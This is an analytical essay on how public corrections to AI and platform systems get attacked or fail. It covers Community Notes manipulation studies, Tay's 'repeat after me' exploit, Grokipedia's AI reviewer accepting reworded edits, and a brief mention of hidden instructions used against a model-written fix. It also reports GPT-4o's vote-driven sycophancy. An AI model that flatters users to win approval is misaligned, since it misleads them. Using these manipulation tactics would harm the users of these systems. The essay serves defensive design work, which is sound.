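Suppose 20 typical users rate a note, with μ and *i*ᵤ both at 0.17. Each "helpful" rating then leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 for the note's helpfulness and viewpoint to explain. If ten users are at 0.5 and ten are at −0.5, viewpoint can't explain why all of them like the note, so

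*i*ₙ = (20 × 0.66) / (20 + 9) ≈ 0.46,

and the note passes. If all *N* supporters are at 0.5, the best fit is instead

*i*ₙ = 0.66*N* / (9 + 2.25*N*),

which is 0.24 for 20 supporters and never exceeds 0.29, however many there are.

| Ratings | *i*ₙ | Note's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "helpful" from each side | 0.46 | 0 | Passes |
| 5 "helpful" from each side | 0.35 | 0 | Needs more ratings |
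| 20 "helpful" from one side | 0.24 | 0.61 | Fails |
| 1,000 "helpful" from one side | 0.29 | 0.73 | Fails |
| 10 "helpful" from one side, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 0.11 | 0.74 | Fails |

A note in this example needs at least 14 ratings if all of them are supportive and half come from each side. This calculation holds the raters' own values fixed, while X re-estimates everything together every hour.

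### Hostile minorities in a simulated crowd

It is hard to check the algorithm's decisions on real notes because there is no agreed answer to how helpful each note truly is. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known characteristics, including each note's true helpfulness. They distributed about 1.84 million ratings in the same uneven pattern as on X, then ran X's code on them.

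Even with honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in most settings, and 30% to 40% in the mildest. When raters differed widely in generosity, it left more than 80% unpublished. A lack of ratings is probably a large part of the problem. In a smaller test, where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished.

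Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters, who voted honestly on poor notes but marked good ones as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, only poor notes appeared. By comparison, a majority vote of five reviewers drawn from a pool that was 12% hostile would block only about 1.4% of good fixes, if the honest reviewers made no mistakes.

The collapse came from a filter in X's code that removes people whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter caught most hostile raters while they were few. At around 12%, they had shifted the decisions so far that their ratings counted as accurate, and the filter stopped removing them.

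In another test, the hostile raters marked down only good notes that leaned one way. This began to affect the targeted notes when about 5% of raters took part and hid all of them by about 20%, while other notes were unaffected. In the most vulnerable crowds, 5% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes. A platform might notice that fewer notes from one side were being published, but only if it could reliably tell which side each note belonged to.

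X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts. For a tutor with 200 reviewers, 12% would be 24. The simulated attackers also rated randomly assigned notes. A real group could concentrate on a few notes, so these percentages are a poor guide to the number of accounts needed to block one correction.

### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which a group gets a weak note published. A user's position depends entirely on their past ratings, so one person can build up accounts that seem to hold opposing views, then use them all to support the same note. In a simulation, 100 such accounts with 100 ratings each had positions spread between about −0.4 and 0.4.

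The team then calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold, using X's data up to January 2025. They considered only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks its decisions after that.

| Notes with a score below | Movable with fewer than 10 ratings, positions within ±0.4 | Movable with fewer than 10 ratings, positions within ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (clearly unhelpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
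| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7% that the paper emphasises assumes accounts with more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. With positions shown to be achievable, the figure is 7.0%. A low score also doesn't prove that a note is bad. In the worked example, a note that all ten raters liked, across both sides, scored only 0.35 because it had too few ratings. Some of the movable notes may therefore be good ones that were still waiting for enough ratings. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be moved so easily.

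Selvam and colleagues also proved that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. In the worked example, the note with 20 supporters at 0.5 scored 0.24. If someone at 1.0 rates it "not helpful", its score rises to 0.28. A "helpful" rating from the same person would raise it only to 0.25. Disapproval from the far end of the supporters' own side makes their support look less partisan, so the algorithm attributes more of it to the note.

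Their model of the cost of manipulating one note is

*C* = *c*ₘ + *n*ᵥ *n*ₐ *c*ₐ + *n*ᵥ *c*ᵥ.

Here *c*ₘ is the one-time cost of predicting how notes will score, *c*ₐ is the cost of keeping an account, *c*ᵥ is the cost of casting a rating, *n*ᵥ is the number of ratings needed, and *n*ₐ is the number of accounts needed for each rating. With ten ratings, one account per rating, a $3 monthly phone plan for each account and five cents' worth of labour per rating, the total is $30.50. This leaves out the six-month wait for accounts to become eligible, but an attacker could use the same accounts on many notes.

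Phone plans make up nearly all of an attacker's cost, so the best defence is to increase the number of accounts an attack requires. If only a random 1% of users could rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each rating, and the cost would rise to about $3,000. X has adopted a milder version that still lets everyone rate. It recalculates each note's score from only the ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. The hundredfold increase was calculated for strict 1% sampling, so it does not show how well X's version works.

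The analysis covers only the central formula and leaves out several of X's other safeguards. X makes it harder to reuse accounts by looking for groups of accounts that rate the same notes and by checking whether a note still passes without the most active 0.1% of raters. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, but this attack already supplies them. A published note also attracts new raters, who may vote it down again.

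Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. They had an interest in presenting the system as well protected, though they also published a serious weakness in it. Outsiders can check the attack calculations against the public data. The paper describes the omitted safeguards but doesn't test how many attacks they would stop, so its reassurance about them is weaker evidence than the calculations.

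### Blocking a good correction is easier than passing a bad one

Laprevotte simulated attacks in both directions on an approximate copy of X's central formula, with 10,000 notes for each. The attackers used established accounts.

| Coordinated accounts | Waiting notes pushed over the threshold | Published notes taken down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
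| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

A single account could take down almost a quarter of the published notes because many of them had barely passed. In Laprevotte's copy of the formula, the median score of X's published notes was 0.416. X partly compensates by letting some published notes stay up until their scores fall below 0.39, but this protects them only against small changes.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 published notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Once a note appeared, it received many ratings. People whose past ratings resembled the writer's became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed with the writer gave more negative ratings. The analysis suggests that these negative ratings contributed substantially to the losses.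 They may have reflected honest disagreement, sabotage or both.

For the tutor, how much each error matters depends on the proposed rule. An acceptance rule that makes proposals hard to pass and easy to block works well for permitting something new, because a rejected proposal leaves the children no worse off. It works much less well for banning a harmful hint, since a few people could keep the hint in use. With continual re-rating, a hint banned on Monday might also return on Wednesday. The company could use a lower threshold for urgent bans, but hostile bans would then pass more easily too.

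### The cost of waiting for agreement

In the data Selvam and colleagues used, X had published 7.9% of 1.85 million notes and rejected 4.0%. The other 88.1% were still marked as needing more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for published notes, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it.

Waiting longer often doesn't help. Laprevotte found that a third of undecided notes that met X's other main requirements had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 69% received none after three days.

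The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, examined false claims about the November 2026 US midterms and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them. The acceptance rule may not explain all of these failures, since some of the posts may never have had a good note.

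AI has made notes much easier to write, which leaves raters with more to review. According to reporting listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight AI bots write half of X's notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) adds that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. A tutor that accepted AI-written fixes could also run short of reviewers, leaving children with the wrong hints until someone reviewed the fixes.

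Requiring many ratings also protects against attackers. If X cut the penalty on *i*ₙ to a third, a unanimously supported note in the worked example would need 5 ratings instead of 14, and so would an attacker's note. Laprevotte tested a cut of this size on real notes. Even without a simulated attack, randomly chosen raters marked only about 81% of the added notes "helpful", compared with 91% of the notes X itself published.

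Giving more weight to informative raters may ease the conflict. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, estimated how closely each person's ratings followed the quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint, and weighted them accordingly. The method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. However, the researchers had to define accuracy as agreement with each model's own later estimates, so a consistently biased model could still have scored well. Simulated attacks by coordinated groups still moved the scores of targeted notes, but by 8% to 39% less than before.

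### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal, published in November 2026, would speed up decisions by comparing the evidence for a new note with evidence that X has accepted before. For each side of the line, the software records the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number with positions far from the centre. This gives eight figures per note. A new note must then meet four conditions:

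- On all eight figures, it does at least as well as five notes that X published earlier.
- No note that X rejected earlier does at least as well as it on all eight.
- Its total support reaches a minimum equal to about eight typical ratings.
- It would still meet the other conditions after one more rating of the greatest permitted opposition, on either side.

The last condition is the opposition margin. Laprevotte proves that one more hostile rating can't undo the original grounds for publishing a note that has this margin. The proof assumes that the raters' estimated positions and the list of precedents stay fixed.

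In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the precedent rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Randomly chosen raters marked 85.8% of the additional notes "helpful", compared with 86.5% of the notes that only X published and 92.0% of those that both published. About a third of the additional notes that the rule published before X's two-week lock no longer qualified at the lock, so some of the speed came from deciding before opposing ratings had arrived.

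Running the rule alongside X's formula improved security only against attempts to take notes down. A single established account could take down 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could push through 17.7% of waiting notes instead of 4.0%, because a note now had two ways to pass. Adding a similar margin against false support cut the second figure to 11.9%, but it also nearly halved the number of additional notes and reduced the time saved to about ten minutes.

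A tutor would start without any precedents, and its early decisions would matter a great deal because, under this rule, adding a precedent can make later fixes easier to accept but never harder. If the company kept adding to the list, accepting five weakly supported fixes would make it easier to accept others with similar evidence. Laprevotte's test avoided this by using only precedents from before November 2025. The company could similarly have teachers choose the first set and approve any additions.

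### Corrections without a political divide

Most corrections to a maths tutor have nothing to do with politics, which should make agreement easier to reach. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and 21.7% of those about AI and technology, compared with 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Still, nearly three-quarters of the notes about scams went unpublished.

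Agreement across political lines is also weaker evidence when the question isn't political. People on both sides could support the common mistake about adding fractions, for example. The publisher's staff may hold a wide range of political views, and a bridging algorithm that sorted people by politics would then treat their joint support for the company's workbook as a good sign.

If the algorithm learned only from ratings of the tutor, its line would follow whatever divided those raters most. If that were how readily a tutor should give away answers, support from both ends would be useful evidence about a rule on full solutions, but not about a rule on fractions. The main division might also be trivial. Selvam and colleagues warn that giving the model more dimensions could lead it to reward agreement between people who differ over writing style or humour.

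Placing raters on a single line can also miss a disagreement that matters. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second divide on X, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it to the model reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third divide reduced it by only 0.3%. Among heavily rated notes on which left and right barely differed, X published 71.5% of those closest to the centre of the second divide and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Goyal and colleagues prefer a single line because extra ones may capture noise. For the tutor, requiring agreement between teachers and parents, as well as between strict and lenient raters, would be safer but slower.

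The method does not work with anonymous correction, because a bridging algorithm needs each person's past ratings. Goyal and colleagues explain that X's model treats a new rater as neutral, or zero, until it has enough ratings to estimate a position. Twenty new accounts would therefore give a note in the worked example a score of 0.46, the same as ten people from each side. X has other protections against this, such as requiring a minimum number of supporters from each side and an older account with a verified phone number. A tutor without user accounts would have only an average pulled towards zero, which anyone could raise by voting repeatedly.

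Even with accounts, a small product might not have enough raters. If the tutor received 300 fixes a month and each needed at least 14 ratings, reviewers would need to supply 4,200 ratings a month even if they never disagreed. Fixes for rare problems and in less widely used languages would wait longest. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% overall, and Andreou and Sirivianos traced most of the gap to a shortage of ratings. When they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%.

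Finally, people who see a published note can object to it, but they can't vote on a hint that a ban has removed, because they no longer see it. To get similar scrutiny, the company would have to keep showing removed hints to reviewers while the bans are active.

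## What has happened in systems that accept public corrections

Few systems that accept public corrections are as open to outside checking as Community Notes. For most of the others, outsiders must rely on the operator's statements, partial logs and journalists' tests, which cover conspicuous failures much better than quiet ones. Five publicly known attacks probably means about ten in total if half of all attacks come to light, but about a hundred if only one in twenty does.

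### Tay: copied tweets and learned behaviour

In March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay, meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Anyone could send it a message, and its replies were public. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the filters, user studies and stress tests that preceded the launch. Microsoft expected Tay to improve by talking with more people. Within 24 hours, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had led it to post offensive tweets. Microsoft took the chatbot offline and apologised two days after the launch. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the account had posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it.

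Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies of what users had written, although people often cite it as a chatbot that the public taught to be racist. According to a report carried by Zeus News, Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". This gave attackers control over one public tweet at a time. A correction is meant to change what a system says to other people, and these commands wouldn't necessarily have done that.

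Other offensive tweets came without such a prompt. When someone asked Tay in an ordinary conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it compared him to Hitler. The Future of Life Institute thought Tay first repeated what trolls wrote and then learned to say similar things unprompted. That may be right, but Tay could also have picked up such a sentence from its original training text. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions of Tay as it was before and after the attack. Microsoft's apology includes no such test and doesn't identify the vulnerability. According to Wikipedia, it isn't publicly known whether Tay's ability to repeat users' words was built in or learned.

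Tay is therefore good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but we can learn little from it about how much they can teach one. If a visitor made the imaginary maths tutor repeat an insult, only that visitor would see the insult, unless the company also trained on the conversation. Developers can delay that training. Meta, for example, filtered the public's feedback on BlenderBot 3 by user before training on it.

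### GPT-4o: a failure without an attacker

The clearest case of votes making a deployed model worse involved no known attack. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users could vote thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI decided how to use the votes and whether to release the resulting model.

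OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on those votes. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, while the signal from votes scores the flattering reply three points higher. If votes have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank reply leads by

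(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 1 − 4*w*.

The less flattering answer scores higher if votes have less than a quarter of the weight. It leads by 0.2 points at 20% and trails by 0.2 at 30%. Increasing the weight on votes can therefore make the model start favouring flattery even if no user votes differently.

It is unclear how much the votes were to blame. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The reverse happened in the patching experiment by Murty and colleagues, where most patches did harm individually but the full set helped. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

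The checks before release had a related weakness, because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that had shaped the training. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the measures it uses in such trials include thumbs votes. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results.

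The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The new written instruction was the fastest remedy for a problem that votes had helped to cause. OpenAI could recover fully within days because it could restore an earlier model without working out which votes were at fault.

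OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the numerical results look good. Such a policy would help a tutoring company whose pupils reward the AI for praising their wrong answers, but only if someone tested for that behaviour.

### Three ways of accepting text

Systems that accept text from the public differ in who decides and when a change takes effect.

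| System | What the public can submit | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Edits to articles | Other contributors, who can undo an edit | Usually at once |
| Grokipedia | Suggested edits to a highlighted passage | The language model Grok | After Grok approves it |
| EasyList, an ad-blocking list | Reports of errors | The list's authors | After an author changes the list |

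None of these directly controls an AI system the way a public rule would control the tutor. Ad-blocking rules come closest, since software applies them automatically for everyone who uses the list.

### Wikipedia: publish first, then review

On Wikipedia, contributors can change most articles directly and undo each other's changes (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*). This defence against bad edits depends on other people noticing them. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* (Hart, 2025) describes an active community that watches a page of recent changes. Volunteer administrators, chosen by review or election, can block accounts and internet addresses. They can also limit editing of an article to certain accounts, as they have done with pages about Hitler and the Second World War.

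The number of people who see a bad edit is roughly the page's readers per hour multiplied by the hours until someone removes it. If an article gets 6,000 views an hour, a false sentence that lasts five minutes reaches 500 readers. An article with one view an hour would reach about as many if the sentence lasted three weeks. Protecting only the most popular pages therefore misses long-lasting errors on rarely read pages, which are harder to notice.

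The number of edits that people undo is not a measure of how many attacks there were. Many of these reversals come from honest disputes, and Hadad and colleagues use them to measure disagreement between editors. The count also leaves out successful attacks that nobody has noticed.

This way of working would suit the tutor less well than it suits an encyclopedia, because a Wikipedia reader can see a false sentence, look up who added it and restore the old version, while a child can't see that a rule has removed the best hint. An edit also usually affects only one article, whereas a rule could affect hundreds of situations.

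### Grokipedia: an AI system as the only reviewer

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. A reader who finds a mistake highlights the passage, summarises the proposed change and can add replacement text and sources. Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion, gives a reason, and makes any change itself. In the first few months, half of all decisions took three minutes or less, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

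Some people tried to misuse the form almost at once. Hart found repeated requests to state that far fewer people died in the Holocaust than actually did. Grok rejected these requests, so they are evidence of some contributors' intent rather than of damage. The rejections also show that an AI reviewer can stop a crude attack that its developer had good reason to expect.

Grok's decisions were less consistent when a request was less obvious. On Musk's page, someone asked for a claim about birth rates and the fall of Rome to be checked, and Grok rejected the request as unnecessary. When a similar request came in different words, Grok accepted it and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary. Because Grok decided on requests piecemeal, the page also switched between two names and two sets of pronouns for Musk's transgender daughter. A reviewer that judged the tutor's rules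 one by one could likewise leave the tutor with two methods of long division in the same lesson.

Inconsistent decisions help anyone who can keep trying. If each new wording of a bad edit had an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and at three minutes per decision this would take an hour. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model may reject every version for the same reason, but the explanation for each rejection also shows the attacker what to change.

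Honest people may need several attempts too. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage (2026) describes trying to correct an entry about himself that contained invented events. The entry said a magazine writer had accused him of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in a newspaper article, but neither the article nor the accusation existed. A volunteer using a pseudonym asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct them. Grok rejected the request as too vague and questioned the blog's reliability because the subject of the entry had published it himself.

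The second request dealt only with this accusation and added a government press release showing that the plea agreement dated from 19 August, after the supposed article about it. Grok deleted the passage, this time calling the same blog reliable because it came from the subject of the entry. The new request was both narrower and better sourced, so it is unclear which change mattered. Savage later persuaded Grok to fix or remove most of the other inventions.

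Asking for independent sources is a sensible defence against people who want to delete embarrassing facts, but it also makes the system's own inventions harder to correct, because hardly anyone publishes a source to say that an imaginary event did not happen. The tutor's reviewer could check most claims about fractions by working them out, but would have more trouble with a false claim about how one school teaches them.

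### What the acceptance rate leaves out

CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and two-thirds of its own, which by then made up more than three-quarters of the total. In a later, larger sample, DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had approved 76.5% of edits labelled as factual updates.

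Neither figure measures how well Grok separates good suggestions from bad ones. If 90% of suggestions are good, a reviewer that accepts 85% of the good ones and none of the bad ones has an acceptance rate of 76.5%. A reviewer that accepts 75% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones has the same rate. To tell these reviewers apart, someone would have to check a random sample of decisions against reliable sources.

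The labels on submissions don't show how many were junk either, because they describe only the kind of change requested. A false date of birth could be labelled a factual update as easily as a true one. DiResta and Robertson note that 97% of submissions carried that label, and they conclude that junk had not overwhelmed the system. The Tow Center's logs contained spam, vandalism and attempts to slant entries politically alongside real corrections, but there is no count of each.

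More than half of all contributors suggested only one edit, while 13 people made 42.6% of the human requests. The most active submitted over 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages. People this active may be a system's best correctors, and a reputation score would probably rank them highly. Anyone who took over one of their accounts would inherit that reputation.

Contributors also chose subjects that interested them, which were not necessarily the pages with the most errors. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that had received at least two edits on each site. On Wikipedia, the pages that drew the largest share of contributors were often about subjects in the news, such as politicians who had recently died or taken office. On Grokipedia, they included those on Musk and his companies, Hitler, Covid-19 and climate change.

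### When the reviewer stops

Grokipedia stopped accepting or rejecting suggested edits around 24 April 2026, and xAI did not announce the change. DiResta and Robertson noticed when some suggestions had waited for over six weeks. They submitted a simple, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, and got no decision. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found that none had been accepted or rejected in the previous three months. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after the halt had changed.

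By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and people were still submitting about 216 a week on the pages in the sample. At that rate, only about 3,000 would have arrived since the end of April, so much of the backlog may be older. DiResta and Robertson could not find out whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

The halt blocked good edits as well as bad ones, so existing errors stayed in place. A person in Savage's position could no longer get an invented accusation removed. Grokipedia's errors also spread beyond its own site. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

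Grokipedia's edit log had already become unreliable. The site tied each suggestion to a highlighted passage, and a mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have removed many of those passages. The software then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, although in several cases the suggested text was still in the article. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week, and nine of them now appear as rejected.

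This kind of error would make a system with binding rules much harder to repair. If the log wrongly listed some of a hostile account's accepted rules as rejected, the company would miss them when it deleted the rest.

### Ad-blocking lists: one rule for every user

Ad blockers compare what a web page tries to load with a list of rules. According to *AutoFR* (2022), the most widely used list is EasyList. The people who write its rules can limit a rule to named websites. Without such a limit, a rule meant to block an advertisement on one site can also remove a menu or a picture on another, for everyone whose software has downloaded the list. Deleting the rule fixes the problem for these users only after their software updates the list.

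*Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied nine years of changes to EasyList, together with error reports. According to the summary in *AutoFR*, the list both missed advertisements and blocked legitimate content, and most of the errors came from mistakes by the people who wrote it. They were experienced and had plenty of help from the community, so careless corrections don't come only from hurried strangers.

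However, that finding is weak evidence about whether authors are more careless than the public. Authors control what goes into the list, so most of its errors would be theirs even if they were unusually careful. A fair comparison would need the error rate per rule for authors and for members of the public who wrote the same kind of rules.

Most of the attackers in this study were publishers who evaded existing filter rules rather than submitting malicious ones. Alrizah and colleagues identified 15 methods that publishers used to get advertisements past ad blockers, eight of which researchers had not studied before. *Blocked or Broken?* (2022) summarises the results and reports that list authors often took more than a month to respond to such evasion. The same paper cites research showing that some regional lists were less well maintained than lists for widely spoken languages, much as Community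 Notes in Greek had too few raters.

Old rules also accumulate. *Who Filters the Filters* (2018) found that ordinary browsing rarely or never triggered the vast majority of EasyList's rules. A blocking strategy based on the commonly used rules improved performance by 62.5% and kept over 99% of the benefit. The paper recommends regular pruning.

Pruning the tutor's rarely used rules would also remove some hostile ones that nobody had noticed. But a rarely used rule can still be important. A rule for responding to a child who reports being hurt at home might apply once in 100,000 conversations, and a program that pruned by frequency alone would delete it. The company would therefore need a person to check anything related to safety before it is removed, though removing an unused advertising rule usually does little harm.

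### Letting the public report and the developer repair

EasyList's error reports suggest a safer design for the tutor, in which the public reports flaws and the company writes the fixes. A parent who saw a child get the hint "Add the two numbers" for a subtraction problem would press a button to send the problem, the hint and perhaps a comment. An employee would check that the hint was wrong, look for similar cases, write a rule and test it on hints known to be good. The report would not affect other children until the employee had finished these steps.

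This removes most of the danger of a malicious rule. The attacker no longer chooses the rule's wording or the situations it covers, and a thousand fake accounts can't impose a ban by agreeing with each other. A false report about a maths hint is also easy to check, because the employee can work through the problem.

Attackers could still waste the staff's time. If checking a report takes 15 minutes, 300 reports a month take 75 hours, and 10,000 false ones would add 2,500 hours. Software can group reports about the same hint, and staff can start with those that describe serious harm, but attackers can falsely claim serious harm. They can also send true reports selectively. If the workbook's publisher reported every flaw in a rival's hints and none in its own, the staff would improve or remove the rival's hints.

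The design is much less safe if a model writes the fixes from the reports and nobody checks them, as the attack that used hidden instructions against Rapid Response showed.

Speed is the main price. Whether it is worth paying depends on how long the staff take and how many public rules would be bad. Let *q* be the share of bad rules among those that would take effect if the public wrote them directly. Suppose a good rule protects *h* children a day and the staff would need *D* days to write it. A bad rule harms *b* children a day and stays in force for *T* days. Letting the public write rules does less harm overall if

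(1 − *q*) *h* *D* > *q* *b* *T*.

Suppose a typical good rule protects 20 children a day, while a bad one covers more situations, harms 200 a day and lasts 30 days. If the staff also take 30 days to answer a report, direct public rules protect more children than they harm if fewer than about 9% of them are bad. If the staff take only two days, that limit falls to about 0.7%, or one rule in 150. A company that answers reports quickly therefore has little to gain from letting strangers write binding rules.

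The calculation assumes that staff make no mistakes and that all harms are equally serious. EasyList's history gives reason to doubt the first assumption. An attacker would choose rules that harm many children and are hard to notice, so even a small share of hostile rules could do more damage than the averages suggest.

How fast a developer responds depends partly on how much the problem harms the developer. OpenAI acted within days when its main product's behaviour became embarrassing. A tutoring company faces no such pressure over one bad hint for a rare ratio problem. On Grokipedia, suggestions stayed pending for months, and contributors could not get a decision from anyone else.

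The public also gives up control over what counts as a flaw. If the tutor kept children online longer than they need because the company earns more that way, parents could report this every day and the company could close each report without changing anything. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Letting the public submit suggestions doesn't change that if the owner controls the reviewer.

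The company could give back some of this control without letting strangers dictate what the system does. It could publish every report, with its decision and reasons, in a log that later updates can't rewrite, and let a panel of parents and teachers reopen reports that staff closed. For urgent cases, it could let a few identified teachers suspend a hint for a day while staff investigate. A careless suspension would expire on its own, and a hostile teacher would have to keep renewing a suspension under the same name.
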